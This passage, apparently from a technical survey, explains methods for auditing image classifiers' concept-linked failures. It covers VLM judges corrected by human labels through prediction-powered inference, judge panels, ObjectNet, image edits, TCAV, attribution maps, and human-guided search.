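Prediction-powered inference is a more general way to combine a judge's flags with human labels. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for any quantity that a machine-learning model can predict cheaply and people can measure at greater cost. It starts with the average of the predictions and subtracts the average error found on a labelled sample:

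estimate = judge's share in the unlabelled set − average of (judge's tag − human label) in the labelled sample

Tags and labels are 1 for snow and 0 for no snow. In the dusk example, the auditor wants to know what share of the misclassified photographs show snow. The judge flags 25% of them. In a perfectly representative sample of 280, it flags 70, while people find snow in 120. The average error (tag minus label) is (70 − 120) / 280 = −17.9%. Subtracting this from 25% gives an estimate of 42.9%, which is correct.

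The method does not require the judge to be unbiased or its errors to follow any particular pattern. Its 95% confidence interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (tag − label) / n + variance of tags / N)

where n is the number of labelled photographs and N the number without labels. N is usually large, so the width depends mainly on how much the judge's errors vary. Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the formula for averages was already known in survey research as the difference estimator.

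The basic version requires the labelled photographs to be a random sample of the ones under study, and the auditor can't have used them to choose the judge's captions or cut-off. For the accuracy gap, the auditor also has to draw separate random samples from the photographs the classifier got right and from those it got wrong, or weight the labels to allow for the sampling.

With a poor judge, the basic method can be less precise than human labels alone. Among the misclassified photographs in the dusk example, the variance of the labels is 0.245 and that of the judge's errors is 0.261. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a version with a weight λ that controls how much the judge counts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) writes the idea in a convenient form:

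estimate = human share + λ × (judge's share in the full set − judge's share in the labelled sample)

If λ is 0, the judge has no influence, and if it is 1, the estimate is the basic one. Suppose the labelled sample contains too many images with easily visible snow. People find snow in 45% of the sample, while the judge flags 30% of the sample and 25% of the full set. With λ = 0.46, roughly the best value for this judge, the estimate is 45% − 0.46 × (30% − 25%) = 42.7%.

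The estimate is unbiased for any λ fixed in advance, and with a good choice of λ it is never less precise than an estimate from the human labels alone. The number of labels the judge saves depends on how strongly its answers correlate with the human labels. With a very large unlabelled set, the judge from the dusk example would save about 16% of the labels on the misclassified photographs, and the judge with independent errors would save about half. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas and software for calculating how many labels are needed before the study begins.

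The auditor can also decide one photograph at a time which to label. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) prioritizes cases where the model is uncertain and keeps the confidence intervals valid. In its experiments, this method needed over 80% fewer labels than conventional methods. The saving is likely to be smaller with a judge that is confident when it is wrong, because the method would seldom choose the photographs that the judge gets wrong.

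An auditor who moves on to another classifier can reuse some of the work. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that a Rogan-Gladen correction can carry over to a new model as long as the judge's error rates stay the same, whereas prediction-powered inference needs labels for the new model's own outputs. That result is about judging written answers. In an image audit, the label "snow" remains correct whichever classifier is audited, so the auditor can keep the labels. But the new classifier will get different photographs wrong, so the auditor has to recalculate the judge's sensitivity on those photographs.

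### What a second judge adds

Whether adding a second VLM judge helps depends on how the two judges' errors are related to each other and to the classifier's errors. A second VLM may cost less than collecting human labels, but two judges can agree on a wrong answer.

The table compares three ways of using judges in the snow audit. Each judge has an overall sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In the middle column, the judges' errors are independent of one another and of the classifier's. In the last column, every judge has the sensitivities from the dusk example, 95% where the classifier is right and 45% where it is wrong, but the judges' errors are otherwise independent of one another.

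| Tagging rule | Reported gap, independent errors | Reported gap, judges fail at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 12.3 points | 0.8 points |
| Two judges, disagreements discarded | 18.6 points | −3.6 points |
| Majority of three judges | 17.3 points | 1.0 points |

If the two judges' errors are independent, adding the second judge brings the result close to the true 20 points. But if both judges tend to miss snow at dusk, discarding the photographs they disagree on makes snow appear to improve the classifier's accuracy. The judges agree on almost all the easy snowy trucks, so those stay in the slice, while most of the difficult ones are discarded or counted as trucks without snow. A majority vote among more judges hardly helps either, because most of them usually miss the snow in the difficult photographs.

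The auditor cannot tell from the rate of agreement which situation they are in. The two judges agree on 79% of the photographs in the middle column and 81% in the last. Two copies of the same judge would agree on 100%, and the measured gap would be the same as with one copy.

Error consistency, κ, is a better measure because it corrects for agreement by chance. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes CAPA, which is similar but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A yes-or-no concept has only one wrong answer, so CAPA equals κ if the auditor uses firm answers instead of probabilities.

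In one study, nine language models judged written answers to exam questions. They gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were similar to their own, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was partly due to more accurate models also being more similar to the judges, but a link remained for all nine judges after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51% on a multiple-choice version of the questions.

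These results come from language tasks, not from VLMs tagging images, but they are a reason to be wary of panels. The researchers warn that similar errors could undermine the independence of the models on a panel. VLMs trained on similar captions may all infer snow from mountains, even if different companies built them.

Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, compared VLMs directly. They gave six models the same images and questions on 19 sensitive topics and collected ten answers from each model to every question. Another model grouped answers with the same meaning. Each VLM then received a suspicion score:

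suspicion = consistency of its own answers × difference from the other models' answers

The method flagged 142 cases, and human reviewers confirmed 137 of them (96.5%). Nobody knows how many cases it missed. A bias that all six models share gets a low score because no model stands out. For example, all six gave moderately negative answers about government surveillance, and the method did not flag them. Comparing judges in this way can therefore help an auditor exclude an unusual one, but it can't show that the remaining judges are right.

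Liao and colleagues also found that refusal rates varied with the people in the image. Four of the six models refused almost nothing, but Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the questions about images of Asian people and 49.1% of those about Middle Eastern people. If an audit counted such refusals as "concept absent", the judge would have lower sensitivity for some groups than for others. The auditor should record refusals separately and have people label a sample of the images the judge refused to assess.

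A second model could also check the first one's reasoning instead of tagging the images independently. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Models*, tested this with language models on exam questions that contained a misleading hint, such as a claim that most people chose a certain answer. On their own, Qwen2.5-72B answered 83% of these questions correctly and Kimi-K2.5 answered 87.5%. When Kimi-K2.5 read Qwen's reasoning before giving the final answer, accuracy fell to 40%. When GPT-4o did this instead, accuracy rose to 88.7%, although GPT-4o had scored only 81% on its own.

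Each of these figures is based on 200 questions, so the fall to 40% is far too large to be chance, but the rise to 88.7% might be. Wang and colleagues did not test judges of images, but their result is a good reason to have each VLM tag the photographs without seeing another model's answer, and to measure the panel's accuracy as well as each member's. The auditor can measure the panel's accuracy with the same stratified labels, treating its final tag as the output of a single judge.

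## How concept audits compare with other evaluation methods

An auditor who has to label hundreds of photographs to correct a VLM's flags could spend that effort on a different method. The alternatives include testing the classifier on photographs taken for the purpose and analyzing its internal gradients. Several of them use a foundation model for some step, even though they appear not to, so an auditor who switches methods to avoid a judge's errors should check where the new method's labels, images or search results come from.

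### Labels from people

With human labels for a concept, the auditor can measure accuracy on a slice directly. Idrissi and colleagues, who labelled sixteen factors in ImageNet images, summarise each factor with an error ratio:

error ratio = error rate on images with the factor / error rate on all images

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means it is twice as common among the mistakes as among all images.

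The labels cost a lot to collect, but they can be reused to test any number of classifiers. Idrissi and colleagues used them to study 2,200 models and found similar weaknesses across architectures and training methods. They also trained ResNet50s that differed only in how strongly the training images were altered. Random colour changes made the models more robust to unusual colours and brightness, as expected, but also more sensitive to unusual poses. An auditor who tested only for colour would have missed this side effect.

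Rare factors are hard to assess even with 50,000 labelled images. Because annotators could tick several factors, much of the analysis uses a single main factor per image, which leaves only 45 validation images counted as unusually bright and 41 as showing multiple objects. Even if a factor had no effect, a sample of 45 images could give a classifier with 84% accuracy an error ratio anywhere between about 0.3 and 1.7.

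The labels also depend partly on other models. The typical images that annotators used for comparison were the ones a ResNet50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence, so "unusual background" means unusual compared with those images. A language model then chose the main factor by comparing the annotator's written explanation with the ticked factors.

Errors in class labels also affect every method that needs correct classes, including VLM audits. Idrissi and colleagues found that the best models do badly on the factors for which ImageNet's original class labels are least accurate, so some of the apparent weaknesses may be labeling errors.

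### Photographs taken to order

Labelling existing photographs cannot change which concepts occur together in them. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) avoided this limitation in *ObjectNet* by having workers take new photographs of household objects. A computer randomly chose which of four rooms to place each object in, which of 50 rotations to turn it to and which of three viewpoints to photograph it from.

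Placing objects in rooms at random makes the result easy to interpret, because the chairs in bathrooms aren't just the kinds that people keep there. If the classifier does worse on these chairs, the cause is probably the bathroom, including its lighting as well as its tiles.

The finished set has 50,000 images in 313 classes, of which 113 overlap with ImageNet. Six ImageNet classifiers published between 2012 and 2018 performed 40–45% worse on the overlapping classes than on ImageNet.

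The rooms, rotations and viewpoints may not explain the whole drop, because the two datasets differ in other ways too. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) tested models on the objects alone, cropped from the scene with a bounding box, and found that the models did about 20–30% better but still fell at least 15% short of their ImageNet performance. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ObjectNet's images are more cluttered than ImageNet's and recommends scoring that allows for several objects in one image. An auditor should therefore compare slices within ObjectNet, where rooms, rotations and viewpoints were assigned at random, and be careful with comparisons between the two datasets.

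Barbu and colleagues estimate that each photograph took workers about 1.5 minutes, and they paid about $10 an hour. That comes to roughly $24,000 for the 95,824 photographs they received, excluding the cost of building the software and checking the images. They rejected about 48% of the photographs, many because workers who didn't own the object had photographed a picture of it on a screen. If workers made more mistakes with some rooms than with others, the rejections would leave the set less balanced than the random draw was meant to make it.

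The method works only for concepts that people can physically arrange. Workers can move a teapot to the kitchen, but they can't randomly choose which trucks have snow around them. Barbu and colleagues also had to leave out objects that were too large, fixed to the wall or dangerous. Some correlations remained, such as those between certain objects and their usual colours.

### When a concept accompanies mistakes without causing them

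Even a perfect judge can only measure which concepts accompany the mistakes. Suppose a classifier is right on 60% of trucks photographed at dusk and 95% of those photographed by day, with or without snow. In the test set, 80% of the snowy photographs and 20% of the others happen to be from dusk:

accuracy with snow: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 95% = 67%

accuracy without snow: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 95% = 88%

The accuracy gap for snow is 21 points, and correcting the judge with human labels would not change it, because none of the judge's labels are wrong. Anyone who plans to use the classifier on photographs like these needs to know that it will fail on a third of the snowy trucks. Collecting more daytime photographs of snowy trucks would not fix these failures.

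If the auditor suspects dusk is the cause, comparing snowy and snow-free trucks separately for day and dusk removes the gap. This works only for causes that someone thought to record. Changing only the snow would control for all the other causes at once, if it were possible.

### Editing one concept in an image

Some edits need no image generator. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (2022) replaced the background of each image with plain grey, which lowered accuracy for most networks but raised it for the strongest ones. Rotating the background while keeping the object upright didn't affect the strong networks but made the weak ones somewhat less accurate. These results suggest that the two groups use backgrounds differently, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a finding about one classifier holds for another. Some of the accuracy lost with the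 grey background may also be a reaction to the grey, since plain grey backgrounds are unusual.

*LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automated more realistic edits. A captioning model describes a test image, and a language model then changes one aspect of the caption: the subject, another object, an adjective, the background or the type of image, such as photo or painting. The image generator Stable Diffusion edits the original image to match the new caption. In one example, the edit changed the huskies pulling a dog sled into schnauzers, and a ResNet50 no longer recognised the sled.

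The method was tested on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers often rely on context. The table gives the share of images that each model classified correctly.

| Test images | ResNet50 | ViT-B | ConvNeXt | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.4% | 56.3% |
| Regenerated without an edit | 79.9% | 85.4% | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| Random word in the caption replaced | 78.8% | 81.9% | 85.8% | 50.1% |
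| One chosen aspect edited | 74.0% | 79.0% | 81.2% | 48.3% |

The second row is a control. Passing an image through the generator without changing the caption made almost no difference to accuracy, so the process alone does no harm. The generator could still introduce flaws when it has to change something. The third row helps check this, because the random edits altered the images about as much as the chosen ones did, by a standard measure of distance between sets of images. The random edits lowered the ResNet50's accuracy by only one point, but they account for most of CLIP's drop.

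Fifteen people also rated 50 of the edited images. They judged that the original class was still plausible in 95% of cases. A classifier can't get the other 5% right, and this alone would lower its measured accuracy:

ResNet50: 0.05 × 79.9 = 4.0 points of a 5.8-point drop

ConvNeXt: 0.05 × 85.4 = 4.3 points of a 4.2-point drop

The 95% is a rough figure. Prabhu and colleagues checked 500 edited captions by hand and found that only 1.6% had changed the class without their filter catching it. That would account for 1.3 points of the ResNet50's drop. They consider such failures too rare to matter much. But the drops are only 4 to 8 points, so we think an auditor should remove the doubtful images before drawing conclusions.

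### Edits that change more than the concept

An image generator learns from photographs in which concepts occur together, so it tends to change them together. When Prabhu and colleagues changed a caption from "woman" to "lifeguard", the generator also altered the person's apparent gender and made them muscular. Changing "people" to "athletes" altered the people's apparent race. An auditor who used these images to test the effect of occupation would measure the combined effect of occupation, gender and race.

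The snow example shows how large the error can be. Suppose an editor adds snow to the photographs without snow, and in half of the daytime ones it also darkens the sky until they look like dusk. The share of dusk photographs rises from 20% to 60%:

accuracy after the edit: 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 95% = 74%

Accuracy falls from 88% to 74%, so an auditor would wrongly conclude that snow lowers accuracy by 14 points. The same link between snow and dusk produces both this drop and the accuracy gap in tagged photographs, although the drop looks like stronger evidence because it comes from an experiment.

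Automatic checks may not catch unintended changes in an edited image. Prabhu and colleagues keep an edit only if CLIP's image vector moves in roughly the same direction as its caption vector. If CLIP associates snow with dim light, a darker sky could help a snow edit pass. Human raters gave background edits the lowest success score, 3.3 out of 5, because the generator sometimes altered the wrong region. The classifiers were also most sensitive to these edits. People should therefore look at a sample of the edited pairs and note everything that changed, not only whether the intended change is there.

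### An agent that runs its own experiments

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* uses generated and edited images in a longer loop where the agent tests its own conclusions. The researchers tested this method on 130 object recognisers with planted faults. In each one, Grounding DINO looks for an object, such as a bird. SigLIP then looks for an attribute, such as a beach, and the recogniser lowers its score if the attribute is missing. For age and gender, a face-analysis model replaces SigLIP.

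The agent's descriptions predicted the recognisers' scores on new generated images better than three simpler methods did. One only described the highest-scoring images, another ran experiments without checking its conclusion, and the third took the best of ten such runs. When GPT-4 judged which description better matched the planted fault, it chose the agent's in 59–62% of cases for strong faults, where 50% would mean no difference.

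The advantage was clearer on five recognisers that required two attributes at once. The agent found both attributes in four of them, while the version without self-checking never found both. When either attribute was enough, the agent found both in one of five recognisers, probably because it stopped looking after finding the first.

Planting a fault with another model can build that model's errors into the fault. A recogniser meant to respond more strongly to red buses actually responds more strongly to images that SigLIP matches to "a red bus". SigLIP was poor at matching colours to objects in Kang and colleagues' tests. If the version used here has the same weakness, the recogniser might respond to a red car next to a white bus, and an agent that correctly reported this would lose marks.

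The researchers also tested how a biased image generator affects the agent. For a recogniser that responded more strongly to ties worn by men, they secretly changed "a person" in the agent's prompts to "a man" or "a woman" in varying proportions. The agent found the fault every time, but it needed more rounds when the generator mostly drew men, because nearly every image of a tie then showed a man and the agent had few images of women wearing ties for comparison.

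Real photographs supported the direction of the agent's findings about two existing models, but the effects differed in size. CLIP's average score for wine glasses was 0.06 higher with the suspected attribute than without it on generated images, and 0.01 higher on real ones. For the object detector YOLOv8 and people on bikes, the difference was 0.03 on generated images and 0.15 on real ones. The real photographs may differ in more than the attribute, which is the problem the edits were meant to solve.

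Ten rounds cost about $3. Each round takes 10 to 20 minutes, and most runs stop after two to four rounds. An auditor can therefore afford to run the agent on many classes and reserve human reviewers for checking its findings.

### TCAV and the direction of a concept

An auditor can avoid language models by defining a concept with images. Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this. For the concept "wheels", the auditor runs a set of images that show wheels and a set of random images through the encoder, then fits a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features. The direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, v, represents "wheels".

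For each truck image, the auditor then computes

sensitivity = (gradient of the "truck" score with respect to the features) · v

A positive value means that a small step towards "wheels" would raise the truck score. The TCAV score is the share of truck images with a positive value.

Unlike Mangal and colleagues' verified rules, TCAV tests whether the head uses wheels, because the gradient depends on what the head does with the features. TCAV still intervenes on features rather than images, so a step along v may give a combination of features that no photograph would produce.

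The TCAV score depends heavily on the choice of layer. If the head is a single linear layer, as in the ResNet18 that Hu and colleagues examined, the truck score is w · features + a constant. Its gradient is w for every image, so the sensitivity to a concept vector v is always w · v, and the TCAV score is either 0% or 100%. The auditor would have to use an earlier layer or report w · v itself. Even in an earlier layer, the TCAV score depends only on the signs of the sensitivities, so a concept with a tiny positive effect on every truck gets the same 100% as one with a large effect.

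Any two sets of images will produce some direction, even if neither set has anything to do with wheels. The usual safeguard is to repeat the procedure with different random images, and with random images in place of the wheel images. If the scores for "wheels" aren't consistently different from the scores for the random sets, the auditor should discard the concept.

TCAV doesn't use a vision-language model as the judge, so it avoids the errors that captions, negation and words written on objects can cause. It can also test concepts that captions rarely mention, such as the marker that one hospital puts on its X-rays. But each new concept requires new example images, so the auditor can't test thousands of phrases from a list. The examples also introduce errors. If all the pictures of wheels show roads, v will partly represent roads, just as a CLIP vector for "wheels" might.

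TCAV and text-to-concept can be combined. With text-to-concept's alignment map W, the direction in the classifier's features that most increases the unscaled "wheels" score is Wᵀ · (concept vector). Using this direction as v in TCAV would allow it to test any concept that can be described in text, but would also introduce errors from CLIP and the map.

### Attribution maps and two checks on them

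An attribution map gives every pixel a number for its influence on a prediction. A simple method uses the gradient of the class score with respect to each pixel, and another multiplies this gradient by the pixel's value. Neither method needs a list of concepts or example images, so a map can highlight something nobody suspected, such as a watermark in a corner.

A saliency map shows which part of an image influenced the classifier, but not which property of that part mattered. A highlighted wing could matter because of its colour, shape or texture. Some concepts, such as the overall darkness of a photograph, have no specific region to highlight.

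Before trusting a type of saliency map, an auditor can randomise the classifier's weights and draw the map again. This erases what the classifier learned, so if the new map looks much the same, the original can't have been showing what the classifier had learned. Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel value can fail this test. Black pixels have the value 0, so these maps give them no influence whatever the weights are, and the outline of a bright object on a dark background can remain visible even when the classifier recognises nothing.

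The second check compares two classifiers that behave identically. Suppose one computes the score w · x + b for an image x. The other receives every image with a constant image c added to it and subtracts w · c to compensate:

w · (x + c) + b − w · c = w · x + b

The two classifiers always give equal scores and have equal gradients. But the gradient multiplied by the pixel value is wᵢxᵢ for the first classifier and wᵢ(xᵢ + cᵢ) for the second. The two maps therefore differ even though the classifiers treat every photograph the same way, so part of the map depends on which numbers were chosen to represent black and white.

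Even when maps pass both checks, someone has to look at many of them and decide what the highlighted regions have in common.

### What people conclude from a group of mistakes

Methods that cluster mistakes, such as Domino, rely on people in the same way if nobody trusts the names generated for the clusters. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people draw the right conclusions from such groups. They used a ResNet18 trained to detect objects in COCO photographs and chose five kinds of object: airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each, they produced four groups of images with Domino, four with a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot, and four by drawing misclassified images at random.

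The participants were 15 computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each looked at 12 groups of images without knowing where the groups came from. For each group, they saw 20 images with the model's mistakes marked and wrote a hypothesis about where the model does badly, such as "broccoli on pizza". They then ticked the images that fitted the hypothesis and rated how hard the group was to describe. Three people saw each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 hypotheses.

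Johnson and colleagues then checked whether the hypotheses were true. They used CLIP to rank other photographs of the same object by how well they matched a hypothesis, and selected up to 40 that actually matched. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the model's accuracy on these photographs was more than 20 points below its overall accuracy on the object. They found fewer than 15 matching photographs for 44 hypotheses, so the first column below covers the other 136.

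| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the hypothesis, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random mistakes | 35% | 8.8 |

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than the random mistakes, but only Domino's groups led to a statistically significant increase in correct hypotheses. About half of the hypotheses that participants formed from PlaneSpot's groups were wrong.

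Earlier work often took coherence, meaning how many images in a group fit one description, as a sign that a method had found a real failure. Here, the number of fitting images had a correlation of only 0.06 with whether the hypothesis was correct. When at least 15 of the 20 images fit, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% for the two algorithms overall.

Johnson and colleagues suggest that the algorithms pick out the mistakes within a group. Suppose a dataset has 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees, and the model misses 60 of them, or 30%, the same rate as for all giraffes. An algorithm that favours mistakes could show 20 of these photographs, 18 of them missed. The description "giraffes behind trees" would fit all 20, but it would be wrong to conclude that trees make the model miss more giraffes.

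People also disagreed about what they saw. All three participants gave the same hypothesis for only 25% of the 40 groups from the two algorithms, and they gave three different hypotheses for 30%. If an audit report contains only one analyst's reading of a cluster, its findings may therefore depend on which analyst read it.

The study's sample of fifteen students is small, and experts on a subject might do better with images from their field. Because CLIP chose the photographs for the check, the results apply only to images in which CLIP recognised the description. The researchers could reject wrong matches, but they could not see correct ones that CLIP ranked too low.

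Several participants said they would have liked to test their hypothesis on more images. This would have shown them early that the model does just as well on other giraffes behind trees.

### Letting people steer the search

AdaVision, a tool that Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, developed, offers this kind of check. The user types a description such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from a collection of five billion. After the tool runs the classifier on them, the user marks a few results as passed, failed or off-topic. The next search uses a mixture of the description's vector and the vectors of images that failed:

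new query = a point between (mean of up to three images, randomly weighted) and (description)

Each round therefore moves towards images that resemble earlier failures. GPT-3 suggests further descriptions based on the ones that produced many failures.

Forty people with training in machine learning used the tool for 15 to 20 minutes, and spent another session with a simpler version that only searched for the typed description. They tested an image classifier, an object detector and a captioning model, and found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. Twelve of the 40 found at least two distinct kinds of failure with it, while only one person did so with the simpler version. Some users discovered that a classifier that does well on ImageNet tends to label kitchen countertops "microwave".

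Gao and colleagues also compared AdaVision with Domino on two classifiers. Each method proposed 30 descriptions of weak spots in six classes, and the researchers measured how often the classifiers failed on new web images that matched the descriptions. Domino's descriptions came from one of two captioning methods.

| Source of the description | ViT-H/14 fails | ResNet50 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Class name only | 1.3% | 15.7% |
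| Domino, first captioning method | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, second captioning method | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

These figures exclude the Domino descriptions that made no sense or did not mention the class, which made up 62% of the first captioning method's output and 33% of the second's. One of them was "a photo of skiing at sandal".

The comparison favours AdaVision in some respects. Its users searched the same web collection that later supplied the test images, while Domino had only ImageNet's 50 validation images per class. ViT-H/14 misclassifies about six of those 50, which leaves Domino very few errors to cluster. One of the researchers also ran the AdaVision sessions for two of the six classes. The result is good evidence that people who can look at new images find worse failures, but weaker evidence that Domino's clustering is at fault.

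Retraining ViT-H/14 on 600 images from the AdaVision descriptions raised its accuracy on new images that fitted the same descriptions from 72.6% to 91.2%, with no loss on ImageNet. Retraining on 600 ordinary web images of the six classes raised it to 82.5%, so about half of the improvement did not depend on the failures that people had found.

AdaVision retrieves images with CLIP, which Gao and colleagues expect to work poorly for medical or satellite images and for complicated descriptions. People correct wrong matches, but they never see failures that CLIP does not retrieve. A high failure rate among retrieved images also does not show how common the failure is in the photographs the classifier will handle.

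### Comparing methods on known faults

A fair comparison requires classifiers whose faults are known in advance. Gao and colleagues ran two methods on the same classifiers, but the faults had arisen naturally, so the share each method found is unknown. The benchmark of 130 recognisers has planted faults, but its agents and baselines all rely on foundation models, and it does not include TCAV, attribution maps or human-labelled attributes.

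Before choosing a method, an auditor can run a small comparison using two copies of the classifier. The auditor trains one copy on data in which a chosen concept accompanies a class 95% of the time, as water accompanies waterbirds in Waterbirds, and the other on data in which the two are unrelated. Running each candidate method on both copies shows whether it finds the planted fault in the first and whether it falsely reports that fault in the second. People should assign the concept labels for this test, since a fault defined by CLIP would favor methods that use CLIP. A planted fault is probably stronger and simpler than most natural ones, so a method that misses it is unlikely to be worth using.

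### Which method suits which question

| Method | What it can establish | Main cost | Whose errors it inherits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slices tagged by a VLM | Whether accuracy differs with and without a concept | A few hundred human labels per concept | The judge's, unless human labels correct them |
| Human-labelled attributes | The same, without a judge | Labels for the whole test set | The annotators', and those of any model that chose the reference images |
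| Photographs taken to order | The effect of a concept assigned at random | New photographs of every class | The photographers', and any imbalance from rejected images |
| Edited or generated images | The effect of an edit on the prediction | Computing, and people to check the edits | The image generator's, and those of models that write or filter the edits |
| TCAV | Whether a direction in the features affects a class score | Example images, and access to the classifier's internals | Whatever else the example images have in common |
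| Attribution maps | Which regions influence a prediction | Access to gradients, and time to look at the maps | The map's formula and the viewer's interpretation |
| Clusters that people describe | Candidate failures | About an hour per dozen clusters, plus a check on new images | The clustering's preference for mistakes, and the viewer's interpretation |
| Search guided by people | Real examples of a failure | 15 to 20 minutes per session | The retrieval model's, and the limits of what users think of |

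To find out how often a classifier fails when a known concept is present, an auditor should use existing human labels or, if there are none, VLM tags together with a stratified sample labeled by humans. If nobody knows which concepts to test, it is better to start with a guided search or a cluster of mistakes, then measure the failure rate on new images.

Deciding what to repair requires evidence about causes. For objects that people can move, the best evidence comes from photographs taken for the purpose. For snow or dusk, edited images are usually the only practical option, and the auditor needs to check what else the edit changed. TCAV is worth the extra work when the concept is hard to put into words or the auditor wants to know whether the classifier's head uses it. An attribution map can help explain a single surprising prediction, but it should not be the only evidence for a claim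 about the classifier as a whole.
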